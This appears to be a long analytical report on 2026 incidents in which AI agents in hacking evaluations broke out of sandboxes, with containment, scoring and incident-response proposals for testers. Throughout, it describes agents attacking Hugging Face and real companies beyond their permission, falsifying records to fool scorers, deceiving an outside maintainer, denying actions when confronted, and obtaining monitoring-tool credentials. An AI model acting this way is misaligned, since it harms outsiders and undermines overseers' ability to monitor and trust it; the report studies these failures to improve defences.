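The mildest episode in the comparison comes from a footnote in OpenAI's September 2024 system card. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. For example, the organisers had designed one challenge to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. The model still broke into the assigned target, so the challenge was just easier than its designers had thought.

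| Episode | Permitted? | Served the purpose? | Who bore the consequences? | Can somebody undo it? | Disclosed? | Stopped or asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple solution to a hard contest challenge | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Nothing to undo | Nothing to report | No reason to |
| Mythos Preview escapes on request | Yes | Yes | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, by email | Not after succeeding |
| o1-preview takes the flag through the host | Unclear | No | OpenAI | Yes | Unknown | No |
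| Mythos Preview ends everyone's evaluations | Only for one | No | Other users | By running them again | Unknown | No |
| Mythos Preview posts its exploit | No | No | Anthropic, perhaps others | Not fully | Yes, to the whole world | No |
| Anthropic's internal model enters a company's systems | No | No | The company | Partly | No, but it hid nothing | Yes, but late |
| Mythos 5 tries to deceive a maintainer in AISI's test | No | No | Strangers | Partly | No, it disguised its activity | No |
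| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No | No | Hugging Face and others | Partly | No, and some falsified records | A few refused |

The contest solution and the requested escape are resourceful, apart from any unnecessary internet access in the escape. The last four episodes are violations. The mass shutdown is a less serious violation. The researcher had authorised the model to end one job, and it ended many. Anthropic would call the shutdown reckless, a word it uses loosely for cases where a model ignores common sense or a stated safety constraint. That definition is practical because it doesn't require anyone to establish what the model was thinking.

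### What o1-preview should have done

o1-preview's case is hard because it did several things, and OpenAI's published account doesn't state whether its instructions covered the host. Looking for the cause of a failed connection is ordinary troubleshooting. Taking the flag through the host is different, because it turned a broken test into an apparent success.

When permission is unclear and there is nobody to ask, a moderate rule would let an agent go ahead if the effects stay on the tester's own systems and are easy to undo, and the agent reports what it did. This is more lenient than NIST's advice to raise the question with the client's contact. It would allow the agent to diagnose many faults that would otherwise end a run.

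But the rule needs an exception for anything that helps to contain the agent. OpenAI's package repository was also the tester's own system, and breaking into it was the agents' first step towards Hugging Face. A service that controls the test's containers also helps to contain the agent. Under this exception, o1-preview should have stopped when it found the service, then reported that the service was exposed and the target was down, which would have been more useful to OpenAI than the flag.

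OpenAI had reason to be relaxed in 2024 because its other defences held and the model was weak. The final o1-preview, which performed about as well as the version in this case, solved only about 7% of the professional-level challenges. The same habit is much more dangerous in a model that can get through several layers of defence. Developers would therefore be wise to apply the exception to weak models too, before the habit carries over to stronger ones.

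### Does silence count as permission?

AISI had given its agents internet access and had not told them to leave strangers alone. But while it could let them use its own connection, it had no authority to let them deceive the people they reached through it. AISI reports that GitHub, the code-hosting service where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. The open-source maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test.

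The missing instruction helps explain the agents' behaviour but doesn't make it permissible, because the people who could have given permission had never heard of the test. The Iowa courthouse case raised the same problem, though the human testers there at least had a signed letter from somebody who thought they could authorise the job.

### An open violation and a hidden accident

Mythos Preview emailed the researcher that it had escaped, which was good disclosure because the researcher needed to know and could act on it. Its posts revealed even more, in a sense telling everyone else, but posting them was itself the violation. Similarly, an agent that opens the bakery's payroll file after being told to leave it alone has still disobeyed that instruction, even if it says so candidly in its final report.

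The candid report is still useful because it lets the tester repair the damage and fix the exercise. If the tester treats a reported violation the same as a hidden one, the agent gains nothing by reporting and may learn to keep quiet. A fair scoring system would penalise the break-in in both cases and add a larger penalty for hiding it.

In the estimation case, the order was reversed. The model came across the answer by accident and could have disclosed this in one sentence. Its attempt to make the final answer look less accurate was the more serious fault, even though it harmed no outsider and the answer may have been reasonable.

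Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for the agent disclosing it unasked. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI, tested o1 in situations designed to tempt it to work secretly against its developers. According to OpenAI, when Apollo confronted the model about such actions, it denied them or invented an explanation in 99% of cases. The scenarios were artificial, and newer models may be more forthcoming, but the result is a reason to give agents credit only for what they report without prompting.

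The Hugging Face attack raises a further difficulty because the agents mostly tried to deceive the automated judge they expected. METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to get past human reviewers.

Falsifying a record to fool an automated scorer is less sinister than planning to mislead the staff, but it should still count as concealment. A laboratory that launches tens of thousands of agents learns what they did mainly through automated scorers and monitors, so an agent that falsifies its record also misleads anyone who relies on the score, whether or not it has those people in mind.

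### Violations without fault

Whether an action is a violation is a separate question from whether the agent is at fault. If the bakery's tester mistypes the order server's address and enters a stranger's instead, an agent following its instructions will attack the stranger's machine. This is a violation because the stranger never agreed to the attack, but the tester is at fault, not the agent.

"Fault" can mean that the agent had the information it needed to avoid the violation and failed to use it properly. Fault in this sense need not imply anything about an AI's moral responsibility, but it shows what to repair. If a careful agent would have made the same mistake, the tester should correct the briefing or the network. If a careful agent would have avoided it, the developer should also change the training.

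None of Anthropic's four incidents is as clear as the mistyped address, and the models differed in how carefully they treated the evidence. The internal research model made some effort, spending about 50,000 tokens considering whether its surroundings were real and running experiments to find out. Some of the results pointed towards a simulation. For instance, a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies seemed to arrive too quickly to have crossed the internet.

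The model didn't weigh the evidence evenly. It described 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that judged the same evidence piece by piece put the figure at 66%. In replays of this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked the model whether its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

Mythos 5 was more at fault. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, so that it could register an email address. Anthropic points out that such steps are unlikely to be part of a capture-the-flag exercise, and calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent as well as biased. A human tester who needed money to continue would surely have called the client.

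The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is the most awkward case. It tried to give up, but a bug in Anthropic's software prevented it. After that, none of its reasoning addressed whether it had permission to attack the machines it found, and only 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party. Anthropic deserves most of the blame for keeping the model in the exercise, but the model's failure to question whose machines they were is a fault that training should correct.

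### Drawing the line afterwards

Drawing any of these lines after the event may seem unfair because it punishes the agent for doing what it was rewarded for. On this view, a developer trains an agent to persist, gives it a task that may be impossible and rewards it only for capturing the flag, then calls the agent's route a violation when it proves embarrassing.

OpenAI's records lend this objection some support. The company's scorer rewarded agents in training for getting around their environment, and such probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI has also described similar behaviour in very different tones. In 2024 it called o1-preview's use of the host benign, but in 2026 it listed its agents' use of unintended infrastructure among the lessons for alignment.

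Anthropic's findings fit the objection less well. Anthropic searched the training runs of five models for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way around it and then violated it. It flagged roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, and the rate stayed level or fell as training continued. If the models had been steadily learning this habit from the tasks, the rate should have risen. Most of the flagged cases were mild, though, and Anthropic is unsure how they relate to the severe one involving Mythos 5.

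The flagged episodes also show that agents often had reason to know at the time that they were crossing a line. In the most common kind, 42% of the total, the model reasoned in effect that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In another 13%, it looked for a loophole. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had often written that the company was outside their task, and the researcher who asked Mythos Preview to end one evaluation had warned it to be careful.

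An impossible task does not force an agent to misbehave. Anthropic built simulated programming jobs, unrelated to security, that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted this in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The simulations were imperfect, and the models were not being rewarded during the tests, but the results suggest that developers can train a capable model to leave an impossible task unfinished.

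The objection is much stronger for o1-preview. The target was broken, the model seems to have had no clear rule about the host, and only capturing the flag counted as success, so treating that single run as a sign of bad character would be unreasonable. OpenAI still had good reason to call it reward hacking, because otherwise it might have credited the model with an attack that never took place.

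A tester can avoid much of the unfairness by recording success and violation separately. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents in the bakery exercise submit the correct flag, but 60 of them got it through the host. The tester should report a success rate of 54% and a violation rate of at least 6%, since some of the agents that failed may also have broken in somewhere. The 60 agents were resourceful, and a developer assessing the risk of misuse will want to know how they did it. But the developer can't tell from the result whether they could have attacked the order server.

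If the instructions didn't mention the host, the tester should add the rule before the next run and penalise only agents that break it after that. It would also help to credit an agent that reports the opening without using it, because the agent would then have less reason to go through it to get the flag. Companies have long paid human researchers for such reports through bug bounties.

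## Designs that limit what the agent can reach

Fair scoring can discourage an agent from using a way out of its test environment, but people outside are safer if there is no way out. After the break-ins of 2026, developers and testing organisations changed both their test environments and the tasks they set. Four questions help compare these designs: what must be true for the design to work, which known incident it would have prevented, how much realism or convenience it sacrifices, and how good the evidence for it is.

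Hacking exercises were easy to neglect because they contained nothing worth stealing. Anthropic admits that an exercise with only fictional companies may look low-risk. In April 2026 the company began a large security effort, moved about 150 product engineers onto it and related work, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Yet Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Besides protecting what is inside a system, as security teams usually do, the people running a hacking test must also protect those outside it.

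### Physical separation and purpose-built software

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, dealt with a version of this problem a decade earlier, at the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven automated systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own, with no human help. Their machines had no connection to any outside network, and a robotic arm carried the results out on discs.

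DARPA also built an operating system for the contest, called DECREE. An ordinary operating system offers programs hundreds of system calls, which are requests for services such as opening a file or a network connection. DECREE offered only seven, enough to send and receive data, manage memory, get random numbers and stop. It used its own program format, and specialists wrote the target programs for the contest, so an attack that scored points there had no use anywhere else.

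Such a design works only if everything the contestants need is on their side of the gap. In 2016 each system fitted into racks of computers at the venue. An AI agent depends on a large model that normally runs in its developer's data centre, so a fully separated test would have to bring the model inside. An outside testing firm would then need its own copy of an unreleased model, which few developers would hand over. Anthropic's rules for outside testers require only partial separation. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.

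Physical separation would have protected Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, since the agents reached all of them over a network. Purpose-built software instead limits the harm if an agent's discoveries get out. A flaw in a DECREE program endangered nobody, whereas OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a commercial package repository, and its maker then had to fix them for its other customers.

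The drawback is that the test is less realistic. A developer wants to know whether a model can attack Linux or Chrome, and success against a system with seven calls is only indirect evidence of that. DARPA made the contest more realistic by recreating some famous flaws, including Heartbleed, in its programs. The winning system, Mayhem, then finished last against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference, whose organisers adopted DECREE for that competition. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, used real open-source software instead, so the competing systems were also able to find real flaws that nobody had planted.

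The 2016 contest shows that people can run a large hacking test in isolation. It is weak evidence that the isolation would work today, because the contestants were specialised programs that couldn't have looked for a way out.

### Virtual machines with two layers of network limits

OpenAI kept its networks but restricted how agents can use them. It now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual machines. One set of network limits applies at the sandbox, and an independent set applies across the wider cluster of machines. Further controls should prevent a compromised workload from changing its own limits or creating a new route out. OpenAI aims to leave few paths out, if any, even if agents take over a whole cluster.

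The two layers help only if they have no exception in common. In July, OpenAI's network rules included an exception for the package repository. A second layer with the same exception would have made no difference, so this design would have protected Hugging Face only if the repository had also been removed.

An independent second layer looks more useful against mistakes. At Irregular, the testing company behind Anthropic's incidents, one configuration error was enough to put agents on the open internet. With a second layer, somebody would have had to make a similar error twice for that to happen. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations is consistent with this. Its models had used various misconfigurations, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

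OpenAI's own experience is less reassuring, because the September escape happened after the company's first round of upgrades and involved another supporting service. The number of layers probably matters less than what they all let through.

The changes also slowed OpenAI's research, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted in its summary of OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from these sandboxes, and has since decided case by case which work can resume. Slower research is easiest to accept for hacking tests. A laboratory that imposed the same limits on every experiment would have good reason to ask whether they were all necessary.

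### Removing shared services and credentials

Agents in separate sandboxes can communicate through a service they share. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the package repository. They needed the login to fetch packages, but it also let them leave files for one another. According to OpenAI, agents used it to build their first message board in May, without exploiting any flaw.

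OpenAI first tried to keep the repository but restrict it. On 5 and 6 July, after agents took control of the repository and its activity caused an outage, the company removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave notes there, and the Hugging Face attack followed. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to the repository, and it later removed the service from them completely.

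This sequence is the best evidence for removing a service rather than repairing it, because the partial fix lasted about a day. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI also stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July, so the agents that had been using the board were gone too.

Even where a service has to stay, a separate login for each agent is worth having because it lets staff see which agent made a request and cut off that agent alone. Separate logins would not have stopped the agents from using a flaw in the repository, but they would have made the message board harder to build and easier to trace. They add some administration, which software can mostly handle.

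Removing a service is easy only when nobody needs it. Agents frequently install packages, so a tester who removes the package repository must supply the packages another way.

### Supplying software and data in advance

The simplest substitute is to put the software in the sandbox before the run begins. The tester builds a fixed collection of tools and packages, which the agent can read, but the agent can't request more. In the bakery exercise, this might mean a standard set of security tools and a copy of the documentation for the order server's software.

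AISI opened an internet connection because it wanted agents to find their own tools, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of incidents at outside testers. Preloading a collection of tools would have removed part of that reason by giving agents the tools they needed, but it would not have let AISI see which ones they would find on their own.

Some of OpenAI's earliest trouble came from missing data rather than missing software. The designers of the spreadsheet and protein database tasks in May could have avoided it by copying the files into the sandbox. When a laboratory closes a network, any task with an unnoticed need for outside access becomes impossible. The laboratory should therefore recheck its tasks, because agents with impossible tasks may have more reason to leave the sandbox.

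The tester has to predict what an agent will need. A poor prediction makes the model look weaker than it is, since a real attacker could download the missing tool. Testers can reduce this error by letting the agent stop early and list what it lacked, then adding the reasonable items and rerunning the exercise.

### Testing every path before a run

The open internet connection behind Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about six months. The earliest of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until late July. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed the problem the same day.

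Anthropic now asks testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. Before testers first use a sandbox, the model under test should look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. It should make the attempt without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs.

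A rehearsal in which no agent gets out means little unless it is about as extensive as the evaluation. If an agent has a one-in-500 chance of finding an opening in any given run, a single rehearsal run will almost certainly reveal nothing, but there is about an 86% chance that at least one agent gets out in 1,000 runs.

A basic check of the connections would very probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, because the path was already open. It would have done little to protect Hugging Face, where agents opened a path through flaws that nobody knew about. A serious escape attempt beforehand might have found those flaws, and OpenAI has since begun using its own models for this kind of testing. At AISI, a connection check would only have confirmed that the connection was working as intended.

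The basic check takes minutes and doesn't affect realism, so there seems to be little reason to skip it. The supervised escape attempt is much more demanding. It requires skilled staff and a second sandbox, and testers should repeat it for each new model.

### Tasks that don't push the agent outwards

Agents often looked for a way out of their containers because something was wrong with the task. Better tasks can give agents less reason to do this, but they can't keep an agent contained.

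Developers could remove impossible tasks, but these are hard to identify. If the estimate by ExploitGym's creators is right, dropping the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved would still leave at least 70 to 160 impossible ones, which models have presumably passed by some unintended route. It might also remove a few tasks that are possible but very hard, which developers most need when a stronger model arrives. A worked solution is better proof that a task is possible, but someone has to produce it, and even ExploitGym's creators didn't have one for every task.

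In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken set-ups and opportunities to cheat, and restored those tasks only after repairs. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the work prevented worse incidents, but several of its models misbehaved anyway.

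A task can also become impossible during the run. o1-preview's target never started, Anthropic's internal research model lost its target after 24 hours, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target. A check beforehand would have caught only the first of these. The tester's software could have caught all three by checking the target every few minutes and ending the run when it stopped responding. These checks would take little computing time and would keep the tester from counting a broken exercise as a failure by the model.

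#### An honest way to stop

Anthropic's internal model often quit in replays that allowed it to. This directly supports letting an agent report that a task can't be done. In other replays, Anthropic gave the model unmistakable evidence that the systems it had found were real, but no way to quit. According to Anthropic, the model left those systems alone but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

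A model allowed to give up might do so on tasks that are only difficult, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic's version addressed this by requiring a valid reason, which a tester can check. A correct report that the order server is down is useful. If the server is running and the worked solution still succeeds, the tester can reject the report and run the task again. The evidence so far comes from one model in simulated continuations of one incident, so it would be unwise to rely on this measure alone, but it is easy enough to add everywhere.

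#### Names that nobody else can own

Claude Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model both attacked real organisations during Irregular's tests because of confusion over names. OpenAI reports that its model also found credentials for the real site and used them to operate it.

Checking that a name is free isn't enough, because Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package under a name nobody had taken. Names that no outsider can register, or that the tester has already registered, are safer. If publishing the package was the intended solution, as Anthropic thinks it may have been, the exercise needed an imitation registry inside the sandbox.

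Internet standards have reserved domain endings such as ".test" and ".example" for this purpose since 1999. But a model will recognise them and may behave differently in an obvious test. To avoid this, a tester can register an ordinary-looking domain for a few dollars a year without connecting it to a server. Either choice would probably have protected the companies whose domain names matched those in the tests, although an agent with an open internet connection might have attacked someone else after failing its task.

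### Which incidents each change would have prevented

These are judgements based on the published accounts, since nobody can rerun the incidents under the new rules.

| Incident | No live path out of the sandbox | Basic check of connections before the run | Change to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview takes the flag through the host | No, it stayed on OpenAI's systems | No | Yes, a check that the target had started |
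| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | No, agents made the path | Perhaps, with far fewer impossible tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Yes | Yes | Probably, a name nobody else owned |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a package | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, an imitation registry |
| Anthropic's internal model enters a company's systems | Yes | Yes | Probably, a working target or a way to quit |
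| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine | Yes | Yes | Probably, a quit command that worked |
| OpenAI model attacks a real site in Irregular's test | Yes | Yes | Probably, a name nobody else owned |
| Agents act against real people in AISI's test | Yes | No, the connection was intentional | Unclear |

Only removing every live path would have protected outsiders in every case. This is also the most demanding change, because it has to cover services such as the package repository as well as direct connections, and the escape tests on virtual machines show that a strong agent may create a path where none existed. The basic check would have prevented five of the eight incidents for very little money, but all five happened in one company's environment, so the count overstates how often such a simple mistake is to blame.

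### Does a realistic test need the internet?

AISI tested models with internet access to find out whether people could misuse them for real attacks. A criminal's agent will be online, where it can read documentation, download tools and look up its target. If a closed test makes a dangerous model look safe, its developer may release it with too little protection and leave the public exposed to attacks. This is a serious reason to test with internet access, and tighter containment doesn't remove it.

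The argument against open internet access is that the public also bears the risk of the test, without having agreed to it. In AISI's exercise, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but it gave no rules for using the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions when it registered accounts with outside services and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. OpenAI says that these actions weren't required to complete the task. In those cases, the open connection put outsiders at risk and gave AISI little evidence of whether the model could solve the exercise as designed.

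Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of whether "the realism provided by internet access" is worth the added danger in pre-release testing. Under the rules it published a month later, tests have no internet access by default. If an evaluation needs access, Anthropic and the tester must first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Much of the containment then depends on monitoring instead of the sandbox, and the monitoring has to work within seconds if an agent can do harm that quickly.

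A stored copy of part of the web is a compromise, but it is less safe if the service providing it can also fetch live pages, as OpenAI's controlled cache could. In May, according to OpenAI, agents working through that cache found six publicly exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. An agent that can send requests to a live site may be able to change something there. OpenAI now limits high-risk work to a cached service, for specific purposes, and approves live fetching for other research case by case. A copy the tester collected in advance would be safer still, but it would soon be out of date and would lack any pages that nobody thought to save.

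A paired experiment would show how much realism an internet connection adds. The tester would give the same model the same exercises twice, once with preloaded tools and stored documentation and once with live access under the strictest supervision available. If the model solved 60% of the exercises offline and 62% online, few people would think the difference worth the risk. If it solved 30% offline and 60% online, the offline test would badly understate what the model can do with access. The tester would then have to find out what the model was using the internet for and supply as much of it as possible in advance.

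Until such results exist, a closed test is the better default. Skipping the precautions can also lose more testing time than it saves. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

### Checking the evaluation firms

Irregular has told reporters that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all one issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents are therefore about managing a supplier rather than four laboratories losing control of four models. Constantin is right about the open connection but too generous about the models, which responded very differently once they were through it.

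When four developers rely on one firm's environment, an error there exposes all four, so any one of them can protect the others by finding it. Anthropic, one of the customers, searched its own transcripts, found the break-ins and notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about its incident.

Developers can't expect to learn about such problems from public statements. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had been affected. A spokesperson said only that there were "no current open issues". Google confirmed its own case six weeks later, and Constantin reports that Irregular had informed the developers concerned in late July. A testing firm may owe its clients confidentiality, so its silence isn't necessarily improper, but customers should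 therefore inspect the environment themselves.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, scope and monitoring, and it resumed outside testing on that basis. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it identifies risky evaluations, approves requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials and stopping a run. Irregular's tests were already supposed to be offline, and both sides believed that they were, so commitments should be backed by evidence for each evaluation, such as a dated record of the connection test or a short test that the developer runs in the testing firm's environment.

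Inspection can weaken outside testers' independence, which is partly why they are valuable. A developer that can refuse a tester's environment has some power over an organisation that is supposed to judge its models. The risk is greatest for a government institute or a research group critical of the developer. Limiting the inspection to containment and having a third party carry it out would help, because the developer would then have no say over which questions the tester asks or what it publishes.

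The affair doesn't seem to have hurt Irregular's business. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Irregular co-founder Omer Nevo says the company has lost no clients and that they want it to lead joint research on how to proceed. This makes some sense, because its staff have learned a great deal from these failures. But if developers don't punish a supplier for a mistake on this scale, commercial pressure is unlikely to enforce good containment, and the checks will have to do it instead.

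### Guidance since the incidents

Before the break-ins became public, most guidance for testers dealt with other problems. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a guide for third-party evaluators on choosing evaluations, designing them and drawing out a model's full capabilities. Testers who get better at drawing out capabilities will also face stronger attacks on their sandboxes. The *Publications* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers support, include briefs from May and June 2026 on incident reporting and on security practices for AI agents.

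AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes that the institute made with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while evaluations run, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. These changes correspond to the main weaknesses in its July test. The Australian government's cyber security website also has guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. Irregular has been preparing a white paper on containment, and OpenAI plans to contribute to it.

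In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop shared practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. A rule requiring someone to test every outbound path before each evaluation would be a sensible early candidate. Testing takes little effort and would have prevented several of the known break-ins, and an outsider could check a laboratory's records for compliance.

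## Who notices, and who can stop the run

A connection test can show that a sandbox is closed when a run begins. If the sandbox opens later, the harm depends on how soon somebody notices and whether that person can stop the run. Detection and response are therefore part of containment, and in 2026 they failed at least as badly as the barriers.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's own timeline shows that its staff came across the agents' activity three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

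| 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package repository failed, and responders found signs of a takeover | OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed testing on 7 July |
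| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected intruders | It locked them out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the repository | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realised they were investigating the same event |

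The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The responders worked out that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and move through the network, but they let the run continue. OpenAI hasn't explained why. They may have done so because a hacking test is full of activity that would alarm a security team anywhere else. The agents had taken administrator control of the repository the evening before the alert, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July.

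The on-call staff's findings also didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who were still unaware of the message board or its significance more than a week after the alert. OpenAI therefore treated the problem as only a software flaw, repaired the repository, and gave the same test to agents that were just as inclined to look for a way out.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One agent captured a benchmark flag three minutes before the shutdown began.

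The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response, and its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's repository. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange a favourite detail. It is also embarrassing for OpenAI, which needed its victim's help to learn that it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

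Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for the week of the attack, when the monitoring produced no alert that anyone acted on, but in June it worked and people decided to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* likewise reports that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them. Better monitoring would help with the missed warnings, but the failure to act calls for different rules about who decides whether to continue.

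### Unread transcripts at Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, kept transcripts of its agents' break-ins, but nobody noticed what was in them. Three of the incidents took place from April onwards, and Anthropic discovered them only in its July review. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began.

Two of the three victims hadn't noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them, so a developer can't count on a victim to raise the alarm as Hugging Face did. It can't count on its own monitoring either. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered a separate episode in which OpenAI's agents took over the wiki.

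Anthropic says that monitoring its logs in real time would have helped. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have left plenty of time to act. These sandboxes were supposed to be offline, so any traffic to an outside address, apart from the connection to the model, was a sign that something was wrong. A simple alarm could have flagged that traffic without any assessment of what the agent intended.

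Searching old transcripts is a poor substitute for noticing a problem during the run, because the search can fail too. The AI agents that ran Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the January break-in. In the much larger second search, a simple first pass picked out the about 2% of transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have found others as serious. But by then, the people affected in January had waited more than six months to learn what had happened.

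### From an alert to a stopped run

OpenAI's most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and whoever responds may end the experiment. OpenAI also expects the security, safety and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is its most useful reform because it changes what happens when staff are unsure.

Under this rule, the June run should have stopped, because the responders had established that the alert was genuine. The rule could still fail if staff call an alert false because they see break-ins as normal during a hacking test. OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on other companies' security controls. For the bakery exercise, the equivalent would be to agree in advance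 that any connection to the payroll machine stops the run, whatever the agent seems to be doing there.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. If it meets both targets, a pause will come about an hour after detection, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. A pause after an hour could have interrupted the agents' spread through Hugging Face's systems, which took most of a day, but it would have come too late to prevent the first theft of data, three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file. A pause can protect outsiders from such a quick attack only if the alert comes while the agent is still preparing it.

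The drawback is false alarms. If a laboratory launches 20,000 runs and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100, staff would have 200 false alarms to examine, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. Tired staff might start dismissing alerts without examining them, which would recreate the problem the rule is meant to solve. Pausing only the flagged run would make false alarms less disruptive. But if agents may be in contact with one another, as they were in July, responders need to pause the whole group.

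#### Finding everything that has to stop

A person with authority to stop a run also needs a practical way to do it. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

Such tools matter because nobody can reliably stop every copy of a model without an accurate list of where the copies are. OpenAI, for example, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

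Monitoring systems also need protection, since an agent that reaches one might be able to stop it from detecting what the agent does. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools they use to monitor agents as critical to security. OpenAI's agents had already obtained credentials for such a tool in July.

#### Naming who decides and who calls the victim

NIST expects human testers to know before they start when to halt and whom to call. OpenAI had an incident plan, but said in August that it still had to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Restarting deserves as much care as stopping. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing although its response leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A sensible rule would require whoever approves a restart to explain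 in writing what the agents did and why they can't do it again.

Under its plan, OpenAI will tell affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. Victims need to know quickly because they may be the only people who can cancel a stolen password or check what an intruder changed. Anthropic found its incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the three organisations on the Monday. That is quick by the standards of these cases, but a company whose customer data had leaked would surely have preferred to hear on Friday. Testers can decide in advance who will notify victims and how soon, even though they can't know whom an agent will attack.

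### A day's warning, in hindsight

Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used agents for coding, rather than during research runs like these. It is now extending the monitoring and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

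This is a retrospective estimate. If the breach began when Hugging Face's servers first disclosed private data, early on 11 July, staff would have been paged by early on 10 July and had ample time to apply the 30-minute rule. A monitor would plausibly have caught these agents, because they discussed their plans openly and at length.

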